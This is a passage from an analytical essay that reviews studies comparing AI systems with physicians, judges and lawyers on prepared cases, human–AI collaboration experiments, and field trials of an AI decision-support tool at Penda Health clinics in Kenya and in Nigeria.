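The dispute over blood tests ended less clearly. MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood measurements in the original records, while the board-certified physicians requested 28.3%. A referee suspected that the extra testing explained MIRA's accuracy. Ferber and colleagues replied that the difference was typically seven cheap measurements per patient, that MIRA ordered no more scans than the physicians, and that the real hospital had tested more than either. However, the simulator offered 246 separate blood measurements and none of the ready-made panels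 that doctors normally order with one click. The researchers meant this to make the task harder for the AI, but it may have favored the AI instead, because selecting 30 measurements one at a time is tedious for a person and easy for software.

The referees paid too little attention to how the cases were selected. The set included only patients whose emergency-department diagnosis corresponded to the final one, so the doctors who originally treated them had essentially got every case right. This rule sensibly excluded patients whose illness nobody could have identified on the first day. But it also means that the 78.1% does not estimate how often emergency doctors are right, and that the test cannot show whether MIRA would catch the diagnoses they miss.

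### Simulated consultations

Google's AMIE, a system built for medical conversation, has been tested with human actors instead of a simulated patient. The format comes from medical schools, where students interview actors trained to play a particular case. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, gives the main results in a table. In 159 scenarios, AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right 78% of the time, compared with 66% for 20 primary care physicians. With three guesses, the scores were 90% and 76%. A later version that could also look at skin photographs, heart tracings and documents scored 80% with three guesses, compared with 68% for 19 physicians.

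All of these consultations took place by text chat, AMIE's usual format but one that physicians rarely use. The doctors had to type their questions and could not see a patient wince. The comparison is fair for a text-based health service, but it probably understates how well the same doctors would do in person.

Liévin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, extended the test to care over several visits. One part of AMIE talks to the patient, while another searches clinical guidelines, drafts four plans in parallel and merges them into one, which takes about 80 seconds. In 100 scenarios, AMIE's management plan for the first visit was appropriate overall 95% of the time, against 72% for 21 primary care physicians, who also had the guidelines. The researchers noted that one sample plan, for a suspected adrenal tumour that causes surges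 in blood pressure, left out genetic testing and did not explicitly consider whether the patient's blood pressure was already an emergency.

While designing the system, AMIE's developers had another Google model compare its plans with reference plans, and the model preferred AMIE's in 75% to 95% of comparisons. They attributed this partly to the known tendency of AI graders to favour AI-written text. The main study used specialist physicians as raters, which makes its 95% figure much more credible. But the patients in that study were played by actors, and when AMIE was later used with real patients, raters found its plans and the doctors' to be of similar quality.

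### Microsoft's orchestrator

The most lopsided result comes from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, which Microsoft researchers published in June 2025. They turned *New England Journal* puzzles into a step-by-step game. The player starts with a short description of the patient, asks questions, orders tests at realistic prices, and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. For example, one keeps the list of hypotheses, another argues against the leading one, and another tracks the cost of the tests.

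On the 56 most recent cases, the orchestrator running on OpenAI's o3 diagnosed about 80% correctly at an average cost of roughly $2,400 per patient. The physicians, all generalists, got 20% right and spent nearly $3,000. Without the orchestrator, o3 got 79% right but cost about $7,850. The orchestrator therefore mainly reduced costs, while the accuracy came from the underlying model.

The physicians' 20% partly reflects the ban on consulting colleagues and references. In addition, when a test is ordered that the real patient never had, an AI makes up a plausible result. Ferber and colleagues told their referees that they had avoided this because invented results are so hard to check, so MIRA gets "N/A" for such tests.

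### How old the models are

| Test | Model and release | Doctors | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE, single consultation, first-choice diagnosis | PaLM 2, May 2023 | 66% | 78% |
| AMIE, plan for the first of several visits | Gemini 1.5 Flash, May 2024 | 72% | 95% |
| MIRA, diagnosis | GPT-4o, May 2024, and o1-preview, September 2024 | 78.1% | 87.8% |
| Brodeur and colleagues, second opinion at triage | o1, December 2024 | 55.3% and 50.0% | 67.1% |
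| Microsoft, hard cases | o3, April 2025 | 20% | 80% |

Every model in the table is obsolete, but a Google Research study gives some idea of what newer ones can do. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) generated thousands of scenarios from a reference work that doctors use at the bedside, and counted how often a plan followed the work's recommendations. On 3,200 scenarios, seven Gemini models without aids followed them between 71.6% and 83.1% of the time, with Gemini 3.8 Flash scoring highest. Web search and merging several drafts raised the best score to 84.6%. Nine primary care physicians, on 200 other scenarios from the same pool, followed the recommendations 50.5% of the time.

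The gap between 85 and 50 is not a reliable measure of how much better the AI did. More than half of the physicians' scenarios concerned hospital or specialist care, and the physicians scored about 61% on the ordinary clinic cases but 30% on the specialist ones. They lost most of their marks for leaving things out, and busy doctors write short notes. The grader was also a Gemini model. Its marks matched those of physicians on 89% of plans, but an AI had written all of those plans, so the check doesn't show whether the model marks a doctor's terse note fairly.

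### Which way the flaws push

Most of the flaws in these tests favor the AI. Before the test, somebody has usually examined the patient, decided which facts matter and written them down in order, which is a large part of a doctor's skill. Text-only cases also leave out information that doctors use and current systems handle less well, such as how distressed a patient sounds. Rules against looking things up handicap people more than they handicap a model trained on textbooks. Rubrics that reward long lists also favor the AI, as do AI graders that give AI prose higher marks.

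The choice of cases often helps the AI too. A language model is trained on text from every specialty, so a test that covers all of them will make any single doctor look less knowledgeable. In practice, that doctor could refer the hardest patients to a specialist.

Some features of these tests favor the humans. The most important is that the AI models tested were old, so the published gaps are a poor guide to what today's systems can do. Physicians in a study also know that someone is checking their work, and they aren't late in a long shift with other patients waiting. Many of them work at teaching hospitals. MIRA's answer key for operations and tests was what doctors had done at the time, so the AI lost marks whenever it disagreed with them, even if its choice was as good or better.

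The net effect of these flaws differs between tests. There is strong evidence that AI beats the typical doctor at the narrow task of diagnosing from a written record. The result holds in Brodeur's test, which used untidy emergency records and blinded graders, and it holds with models that companies have since replaced several times. The evidence on managing patients is weaker, because almost every study of it depends on a rubric or a reference plan.

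Average accuracy counts all errors equally, so it can also hide rare ones that do severe harm. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes NOHARM, a test built on 100 real requests from primary care doctors for a specialist's advice. Among 31 models, the potential for severe harm appeared in up to 22.2% of cases, and a model's safety was only moderately related to its scores on other medical tests. The newer Gemini models in the Google study made major errors in under 1% of scenarios, compared with 2.0% for the physicians on their own set of scenarios. That is encouraging, but graders working from a checklist may miss the errors that kill people.

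### AI as judge

In 2016 the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war-crimes case. The researchers varied whether precedent supported the conviction and whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically. The portrayal was legally irrelevant but strongly affected the judges' decisions, while precedent had no detectable effect.

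In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave the same materials to GPT-4o. Unlike the judges, the model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make it behave more like the judges, but none worked.

*Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and a case that 61 federal judges had already decided. The case concerned a car accident, and the court had to choose which state's law applied. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing between two possible answers.

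GPT-5 is more consistent than the judges, which matters to a litigant who doesn't know which judge she will get, and perhaps to parties choosing an arbitration service that uses AI. But Posner and Saran are rightly careful not to conclude that it is the better judge. The judges may have been careless, since nothing depended on their answers. They may also have been doing something that the scoring counts as error, such as bending a rule to avoid an unjust result. Both experiments measure whether a decision-maker follows the formal law, and people have long disagreed about whether a good judge always does.

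### Lawyers and other professions

Most legal work is more routine than judging and easier to score. Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, published two comparisons with practising lawyers in 2025. In February it compared specialised legal products with lawyers on seven tasks. The best products did better than the lawyers at answering questions about documents and summarising them, but the lawyers did much better at marking up changes to a contract, scoring about 80% against 65%. In October it gave 200 legal research questions to three legal products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers working without AI. The four AI systems scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

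A gap of five to nine points is small compared with the medical results, perhaps partly because the lawyers could use their normal research tools. The tasks are also ones a firm would give to a junior associate and then check. They don't include deciding whether a client should settle, where bad advice could lead her to lose her house and faster research wouldn't make up for it.

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, compares AI with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and accountants. Experienced professionals wrote each task from their own work and produced a finished piece, such as a legal brief or a care plan. Other experts then compared that piece with an AI's without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported about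 71% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

GDPval avoids the checklist problem by asking experts which piece of work they prefer. But its instructions supply all the background, whereas a real client may leave out the fact that matters most. Preferences also show little about how bad the worst outputs are, and two experts judging the same pair agreed only about 71% of the time.

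### Where the law leaves discretion

A biopsy can usually show whether a patient had cancer, but no comparable test can show whether a burglar should have been sentenced to two years or three. Legislators often write standards instead of rules, requiring "reasonable" care or the "best interests" of a child, because they can't foresee every case and want somebody to weigh the particulars. Two competent judges can then reach different results that are both lawful.

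A test can deal with this in a few ways, none very satisfactory. It can include only questions with a single right answer, such as the choice of law for the car accident, but that leaves out the cases in which judgment matters most. It can use real judges' decisions as the answer key, but then the AI can never score better than the judges and gets credit for copying their biases. It can use the majority vote of a panel of experts, but a 4–3 vote is a poor reason to mark the minority's answer wrong. Appeal rulings are not much better as a key, because appeal courts defer to the trial judge on many discretionary matters and never see most cases.

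Medicine has a milder version of the same difficulty. Even after MIRA's researchers gave credit for "continue home meds", the board-certified physicians differed from the hospital's record of home drugs in 11.5% of decisions. A referee asked whether some of those differences were acceptable alternatives, but the researchers thought incomplete paperwork was the more likely explanation. A doctor, though, can follow a patient and see whether the treatment worked. If a judge gives the burglar three years and he never offends again, that doesn't show that three years was right, since two might have done as well. The victim, the burglar and the public may also want different things from the sentence.

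## Experiments in which professionals work with an AI's advice

An AI that beats doctors on written cases might do even better with a doctor's help, provided the two make different mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, gathered experiments that can test this. They searched for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, and kept those that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

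The experiments scored performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result into a common unit, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average), with a slight correction for small samples. If radiologists average 70 points without AI and 76 with it, and the standard deviation is 10, g is about 0.6. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

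| People working with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People or AI, whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The AI, in experiments where it did better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People, in experiments where they did better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

On average, the experiments found augmentation but not synergy. The third row supports Emanuel and colleagues most, because it covers the situation they expect to become normal in medicine.

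In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, people working with an AI were more accurate than the AI alone on one task and less accurate on another. The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks, and the interface and pool of participants were the same. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They removed a net 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 pictures, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is a net four more errors per 100 reviews than the AI made by itself.

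Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. If so, people who are bad at the task, and therefore most need a superior AI, are the least able to supervise it.

How far the averages apply to doctors, lawyers and judges is less certain. Some of the participants were doctors, but many were students or crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. The type of participant made no significant difference to the results, which is mildly reassuring. However, the results varied between experiments far more than chance would produce, so an average is a poor forecast for any particular hospital. The AI systems were also older than almost all the models that beat doctors in the tests on prepared cases, which came out after June 2023.

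In over 95% of the systems tested, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between human and AI in advance. Their average was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the task helps or harms. About 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options. On tasks where people wrote or designed something, the average was +0.19, which chance could explain, but it was significantly better than the −0.27 for decisions. Working with AI may therefore suit a lawyer drafting a contract better than a radiologist deciding whether a shadow is a tumour.

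### Learning when to trust the AI

Berger and colleagues reanalyzed the same 74 papers and found that few experiments told participants the right answers. They think the negative average partly reflects how researchers ran the studies. A typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases with no practice beforehand. Those conditions might resemble a doctor's first morning with a new AI, but not her work after years of using it.

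Conditions without feedback averaged a synergy of −0.17 (95% interval −0.37 to 0.00), while those with feedback averaged +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34). The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers, with synergy clearly negative without feedback (−0.31) and positive with it (+0.30). That makes sense if explanations sound convincing whether or not they are right, and people need to see some outcomes before they can tell which are right.

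But only 24 comparisons had both feedback and explanations, and the interval around their average runs from −0.18 to 0.48. The interval around the other positive estimate also includes zero. Experiments with feedback may also have differed from the others in unrecorded ways. The reanalysis gives good reason to doubt that −0.54 is a permanent fact about people and AI, but it does not show that trained professionals would do better than a superior AI.

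Experience with an algorithm could also make decisions worse. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, distinguish an algorithm's effect on first use from the effect of getting used to it. A tool might help at first but do harm a year later if users gradually stop checking it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them medical, and found that only 51 took account of such changes.

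### Doctors with an AI's advice

Reviews limited to medicine reach much the same conclusion as Vaccaro and colleagues. According to the abstract reproduced by Fitton (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Peng Liu and colleagues analysed 52 clinical studies in 2025 and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician with AI rarely outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, and clinicians gained more when they saw the AI's output alongside the case than when they made their own judgment first. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians using LLMs and likewise found that clinicians with AI did not consistently beat the AI alone.

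In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (2022), however, 21 endoscopists did better with an AI's advice than either they or the AI did alone. They judged 504 videos of lesions from real colonoscopies, with and without the AI's opinion. They improved because they followed the advice selectively. Correct advice more than tripled the odds that they would choose the AI's answer, while incorrect advice slightly less than doubled them.

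Radiologists were less successful in an experiment that Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) describe in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays and compared their readings with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, but showing them its predictions did not improve their average performance. The predictions improved their readings when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain.

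The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions but gave them too little weight. They also showed correlation neglect, treating their own reading and the AI's reading of the same image as independent. By contrast, the radiologists did better when they received the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with an interface for working through a diagnosis with a doctor. It listed where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, criticised each diagnosis, and invited discussion. Seventy US clinicians, 39 of them residents, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered with their usual references, then saw the AI's analysis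 and could revise their answers.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with their usual references | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did significantly better with the AI than clinicians did without it. The three-point difference between the two groups could easily be chance, and the AI alone did not score significantly higher than the clinicians who used it. However, the AI's score came from only 30 answers, and the trial was large enough to detect only a gap of about ten points between the groups. A real loss of a few points from adding the clinician could easily have escaped notice. (The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, apparently the median rounded up, while 87% is the mean.)

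The AI's advice sometimes misled clinicians. In the second-opinion group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after the clinician saw the AI's analysis, but rose in 52.

An earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from giving doctors ordinary GPT-4, even though the model alone did very well. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to their redesign. They may be right, but their participants were also more familiar with AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

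The trial also revealed a problem with asking an AI for a second opinion. In a sample of cases where GPT-4 had received the clinician's three diagnoses, its own list contained all three 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not received them. This happened even though its instructions were to disregard the clinician's input. An AI that repeats a doctor's guess as a separate opinion makes the doctor more confident without adding information, so the software should generate its diagnoses before it receives the doctor's.

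### When the advice is bad

Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, must decide every few hours how much fluid to give and whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied an AI that finds the 100 moments in past patients' care most similar to the current patient's situation and recommends the treatment that was followed by the fewest deaths.

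They first tested it on the records of 6,928 patients it had not seen before. To estimate what would have happened if doctors had followed the AI, they gave more weight to the periods when the doctors had done what it would have recommended. Overall, the AI's choices were associated with better results than the doctors'. But its advantage disappeared among patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, and among those for whom the plausible treatments differed widely. In both groups, the estimates slightly favoured the doctors. Chance could explain that difference, but the drop in the AI's relative performance was statistically significant.

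The researchers then picked six complex cases for an experiment with 228 US critical care physicians. Each case offered 14 to 16 treatments, which five specialists had rated in advance. Without AI, the physicians chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time. Following the AI's recommendation every time would have led to a top-rated treatment only 31.8% of the time. Yet the physicians who saw that recommendation chose a top-rated treatment 56.3% of the time.

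The improvement from 47.1% to 56.3% narrowly missed statistical significance, so the experiment doesn't establish that bad advice helps. But these physicians did far better than they would have by following the AI. When the recommendation was poor, they tended to choose a treatment close to it, such as accepting the fluids but changing the blood-pressure drugs. They did this much less when the recommendation was good. A few wrote that the advice had made them think again about the patient.

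The presentation of the advice mattered too. Other physicians saw a list of options to consider or a list of options to avoid, both meant to leave more room for their own reasoning. Those shown options to consider chose top-rated treatments 47.9% of the time. Those shown options to avoid did so 42.9% of the time, which was significantly worse than with the single recommendation. Some participants found the lists confusing, and many said they would rather see what to do than what not to do.

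In the arithmetic of review, a human either keeps the AI's decision or replaces it, which leaves out the possibility that a poor suggestion prompts a better idea. But the AI in this experiment was worse than the physicians, and Vaccaro and colleagues had already found that people and AI do well together in that situation. The experiment is therefore not evidence against Emanuel and colleagues' claim, which is about an AI that is better than its reviewers.

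The retrospective test is a bigger problem for them. A health system that looked only at the overall average would have let this AI choose treatments alone, even for complex patients, for whom it had no demonstrable advantage. But one of the warning signs, a wide spread of plausible treatments, came from the AI's own output, so the health system could use it to escalate those cases.

### Combining opinions without a veto

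In all of these experiments, the same person formed an opinion and decided whether to follow the AI's. Statistical pooling separates these two tasks. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested pooling in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. They had more than 40,000 lists of diagnoses from physicians, and collected lists from five LLMs available in early 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The physicians and the models answered separately.

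A formula then combined the lists. Each source had a weight based on its accuracy in other cases. Its first diagnosis received the full weight, its second received half, its third received a third, and so on. Suppose the AI has a weight of 3 and lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while a physician with a weight of 2 lists only the clot. Pneumonia gets 3 points, but the clot wins with 3.5, 1.5 from the AI and 2 from the physician. The physician has changed the answer without overruling the AI, but could not have done so if the AI had left the clot off its list.

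Adding a single physician's diagnoses improved the accuracy of every model, even though four of the five models beat the average physician. The combination also did better than physicians alone. Depending on the model, the AI failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of the cases that model missed. Because there are tens of thousands of possible diagnoses, two sources that err independently will rarely make the same mistake. Correct answers coincide more often, so they earn more points when the diagnoses are combined. The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong, so a second AI was a less useful check than a physician.

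It is unclear how much of this benefit would remain with current models. The gain from adding a physician was smallest for the best model, and today's models probably miss fewer of the diagnoses that a physician could supply. The cases, which editors had chosen partly for their educational value, were also not typical of those seen in a clinic. Pooling takes the final decision away from the physician, who becomes one voter among several. Stefan Herzog, one of the researchers, nevertheless said in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* that "it's not about replacing humans with machines".

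Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, show more directly why this can work better than a veto. They used ten existing datasets with over 41,000 judgments, some by dermatologists and endoscopists and many by laypeople. In each, they compared the accuracy of people who had seen the AI's advice with that of a rule in which one person and the AI answer independently. If the two agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average.

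The difference arises when the person and the AI disagree. Averaged over the datasets, the AI disagreed and was right in about 21 of every 100 cases, and disagreed and was wrong in about 13. The reported rates imply roughly these numbers of correct decisions:

| How the disagreement is settled | AI right (21 cases) | AI wrong (13 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person decides after seeing the advice | 7 | 10 | 17–18 |
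| A second person breaks the tie | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| The AI's answer always stands | 21 | 0 | 21 |

People with a veto mostly stuck to their first answer. They adopted correct advice only 34% of the time, while the tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the same kind of case. Using a veto well requires someone who has just got a case wrong to recognise that the AI got it right, whereas a tiebreaker only has to solve the case. Tiebreakers rejected 47% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 80% for people with a veto, but the AI was right more often than not when it disagreed. Attachment to a first answer may also explain why, in Liu and colleagues' analysis, clinicians who had already made a judgment gained less from the AI.

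The averages in the last row of the table, however, suggest that the tiebreaker rule performed about as well as following the AI every time, though they are rounded and cover very different tasks. The rule also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Pooling recovered the accuracy that the veto had lost but did not clearly improve on the AI alone.

On a yes-or-no question, the tiebreaking rule overturns the AI only when two people independently reject its answer. If each person is right 80% of the time, the odds that one is right are 4 to 1, and two who agree against the AI have combined odds of 16 to 1. An AI that is right 94% of the time has about the same odds, so the rule improves on the AI alone below that accuracy and does worse above it. The threshold is lower if the two people tend to make the same mistakes. A weighted formula avoids doing worse than the AI alone by giving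 people less influence as the AI improves, but their contribution may then become too small to justify its cost.

### Whether the doctor should go too

These experiments are strong evidence against letting a professional freely overrule an AI that is clearly better at the task, but weaker evidence for removing the professional altogether. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide their X-ray readings and found that most should go to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. Under that division, radiologists would no longer routinely be able to overrule the AI, but they would still be needed. They also calculated that many more cases would go to radiologists with AI if radiologists learned to combine its predictions correctly with their own information.

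Most of the experiments also left out the main reason for having a doctor there, which is that the doctor may know relevant facts that the AI doesn't. The person and the AI usually worked from the same file. The radiology experiment varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, and seeing it helped. An LLM that can read the history would remove that advantage, but it would still not know what a doctor finds by pressing on a patient's abdomen or what the patient mentions on the way out. None of these experiments measured how much such information improves decisions.

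Vaccaro and colleagues note that humans who lower average accuracy may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious mistakes, but little of the research can test this. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 140 studies, found that most measured short-term performance on a task rather than what happened to patients. In Everett and colleagues' trial, scores seemed to be between two and five points lower when a clinician made the final decision than when the AI worked alone. The scores can't show whether the clinicians were catching fatal errors, because a dangerous next step and a merely useless one both received zero.

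## Trials and field studies with real patients

Penda Health runs 24-hour primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma instead of a physician. In January 2025 it built a new version of a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. Whenever a clinical officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the notes so far and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, and yellow comes with advice that the officer can ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer has to read before continuing but can still overrule.

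Penda's patients have since taken part in two large studies of the tool. In one, clinical officers with the AI made fewer errors than those without it. The other, a randomised trial, did not establish that patients did better when clinical officers had the AI.

### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 106 clinicians, some with an AI tool and some without, over 39,849 patient visits. Independent physicians looked for errors in the notes. Clinicians with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors and 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history. Seven of the researchers worked at OpenAI and most of the others at Penda.

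Patients' own reports differed much less. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had access to AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

This may be because many errors make no difference that patients would notice. Korom and colleagues calculated that the tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Combined with the percentage reductions, these figures imply that reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without AI and a treatment error in more than half. Yet only about 4% of patients said they were not feeling better. Many primary care patients have coughs and fevers that clear up by themselves, even if they get an unnecessary antibiotic or no follow-up plan.

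The measured reduction in treatment errors also depended on the reviewer, rising from 13% when physicians graded the visits to 22% when GPT-4.1 did. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the model that had helped shape the notes it graded.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the AI tool. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who learned something from the tool would still know it when treating patients without it. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the analysis.

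The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Physicians judged the reported problems without knowing which patients' clinicians had access to AI.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (adjusted odds ratio 0.77). Odds and risk are nearly equal when failures are this rare, so the raw and adjusted results conflict.

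This can happen because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If the clinics with many AI patients also had more failures for other reasons, such as sicker patients, the raw totals would make the AI look worse than it was. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

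| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 16 of 400 (4%) | 36 of 1,200 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 12 of 1,200 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 28 of 1,600 (1.75%) | 39 of 1,600 (2.4%) |

The AI reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with AI because most of the patients treated with AI are at the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, so their figure of 0.77 is a better estimate of the AI's effect than the raw rates.

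The estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were only about 12 failures per clinic and the statistical model pulls a clinic's estimate towards the overall average when that clinic has little data.

The 95% confidence interval around the odds ratio of 0.77 runs from 0.55 to 1.08. In absolute terms, the tool might do anything from preventing 13 treatment failures per 1,000 patients to causing one more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, and the interval makes a benefit that large unlikely, though the earlier study gave no reason to expect it. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and the tool prevented 13% of those errors, the odds ratio would be about 0.87. That is well inside the interval, so the trial could neither confirm nor rule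 out an effect of that size. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that doing so would take about 139,000 people.

Ranji's summary that AI "did not affect" treatment failure is therefore a little too strong, since the trial failed to detect an effect rather than showing that there was none. His broader argument doesn't depend on that claim. He notes that some process measures predict outcomes well, while hospitals have adopted others on weak evidence, and nobody yet knows which kind the Penda reviewers used.

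By contrast, University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* emphasized better decisions in its headline. The evidence was that physicians who read 2,000 sets of notes rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher when the officer had AI. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the decisions. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics and malaria drugs, or in how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure or child malnutrition.

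Measuring outcomes after two weeks can also miss benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, so she listened to his chest and heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a heart problem. If she had missed the problem and he had seemed well two weeks later, the trial would probably have counted his visit as a success.

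The tool is also so cheap that a small benefit would justify it. The model cost about four cents per patient. If the best estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients is right, the model cost about $8 per failure prevented, not counting supporting software and staff.

Emanuel and colleagues could reasonably object that the officers wasted much of the AI's advice. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%, and the panel considered their response unjustified 72% of the time. An AI that acted on its own warnings might have prevented more failures. But this AI relied on notes that an officer wrote after examining the patient, and without the officer it would have needed another way to gather those facts.

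### One set of plans, several yardsticks

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) checked AI-assisted decisions against physicians' examinations and laboratory tests rather than relying on notes alone. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers questioned and examined 660 patients. For each patient, the worker drafted a plan, received an LLM's comments on it and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Later, the physician rated the worker's two plans without knowing which had come first. Patients with relevant symptoms could also have laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

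The AI's comments led the workers to change their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Whether the changes were improvements depended on who or what was judging them:

| Yardstick | Before the AI's comments | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers' own opinion | – | AI helped them give better care to 95% of patients |
| Academic physicians reading notes on 59 patients | 63% of plans had an error | 16 points lower |
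| On-site physicians, same 59 patients | 93% had an error | 4 points lower, possibly chance |
| On-site physicians, 450 patients | 64% had an error | 1 point lower, possibly chance |
| Match with the on-site physician's plan | 66% left out something the physician prescribed | 1 point lower, borderline |
| Laboratory tests | Wrong treatment in 7.4% of checks | 0.4 points lower, possibly chance |

The disagreement over the 59 patients is the most worrying result for research on medical AI. The academic physicians, who worked much as Korom and colleagues' reviewers did, saw a large improvement, while the physicians who had met the patients saw little or none. Most of the difference seems to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI recommended more care. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, but the on-site physicians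 may have known that a patient had come in for a different problem or would not keep taking the tablets.

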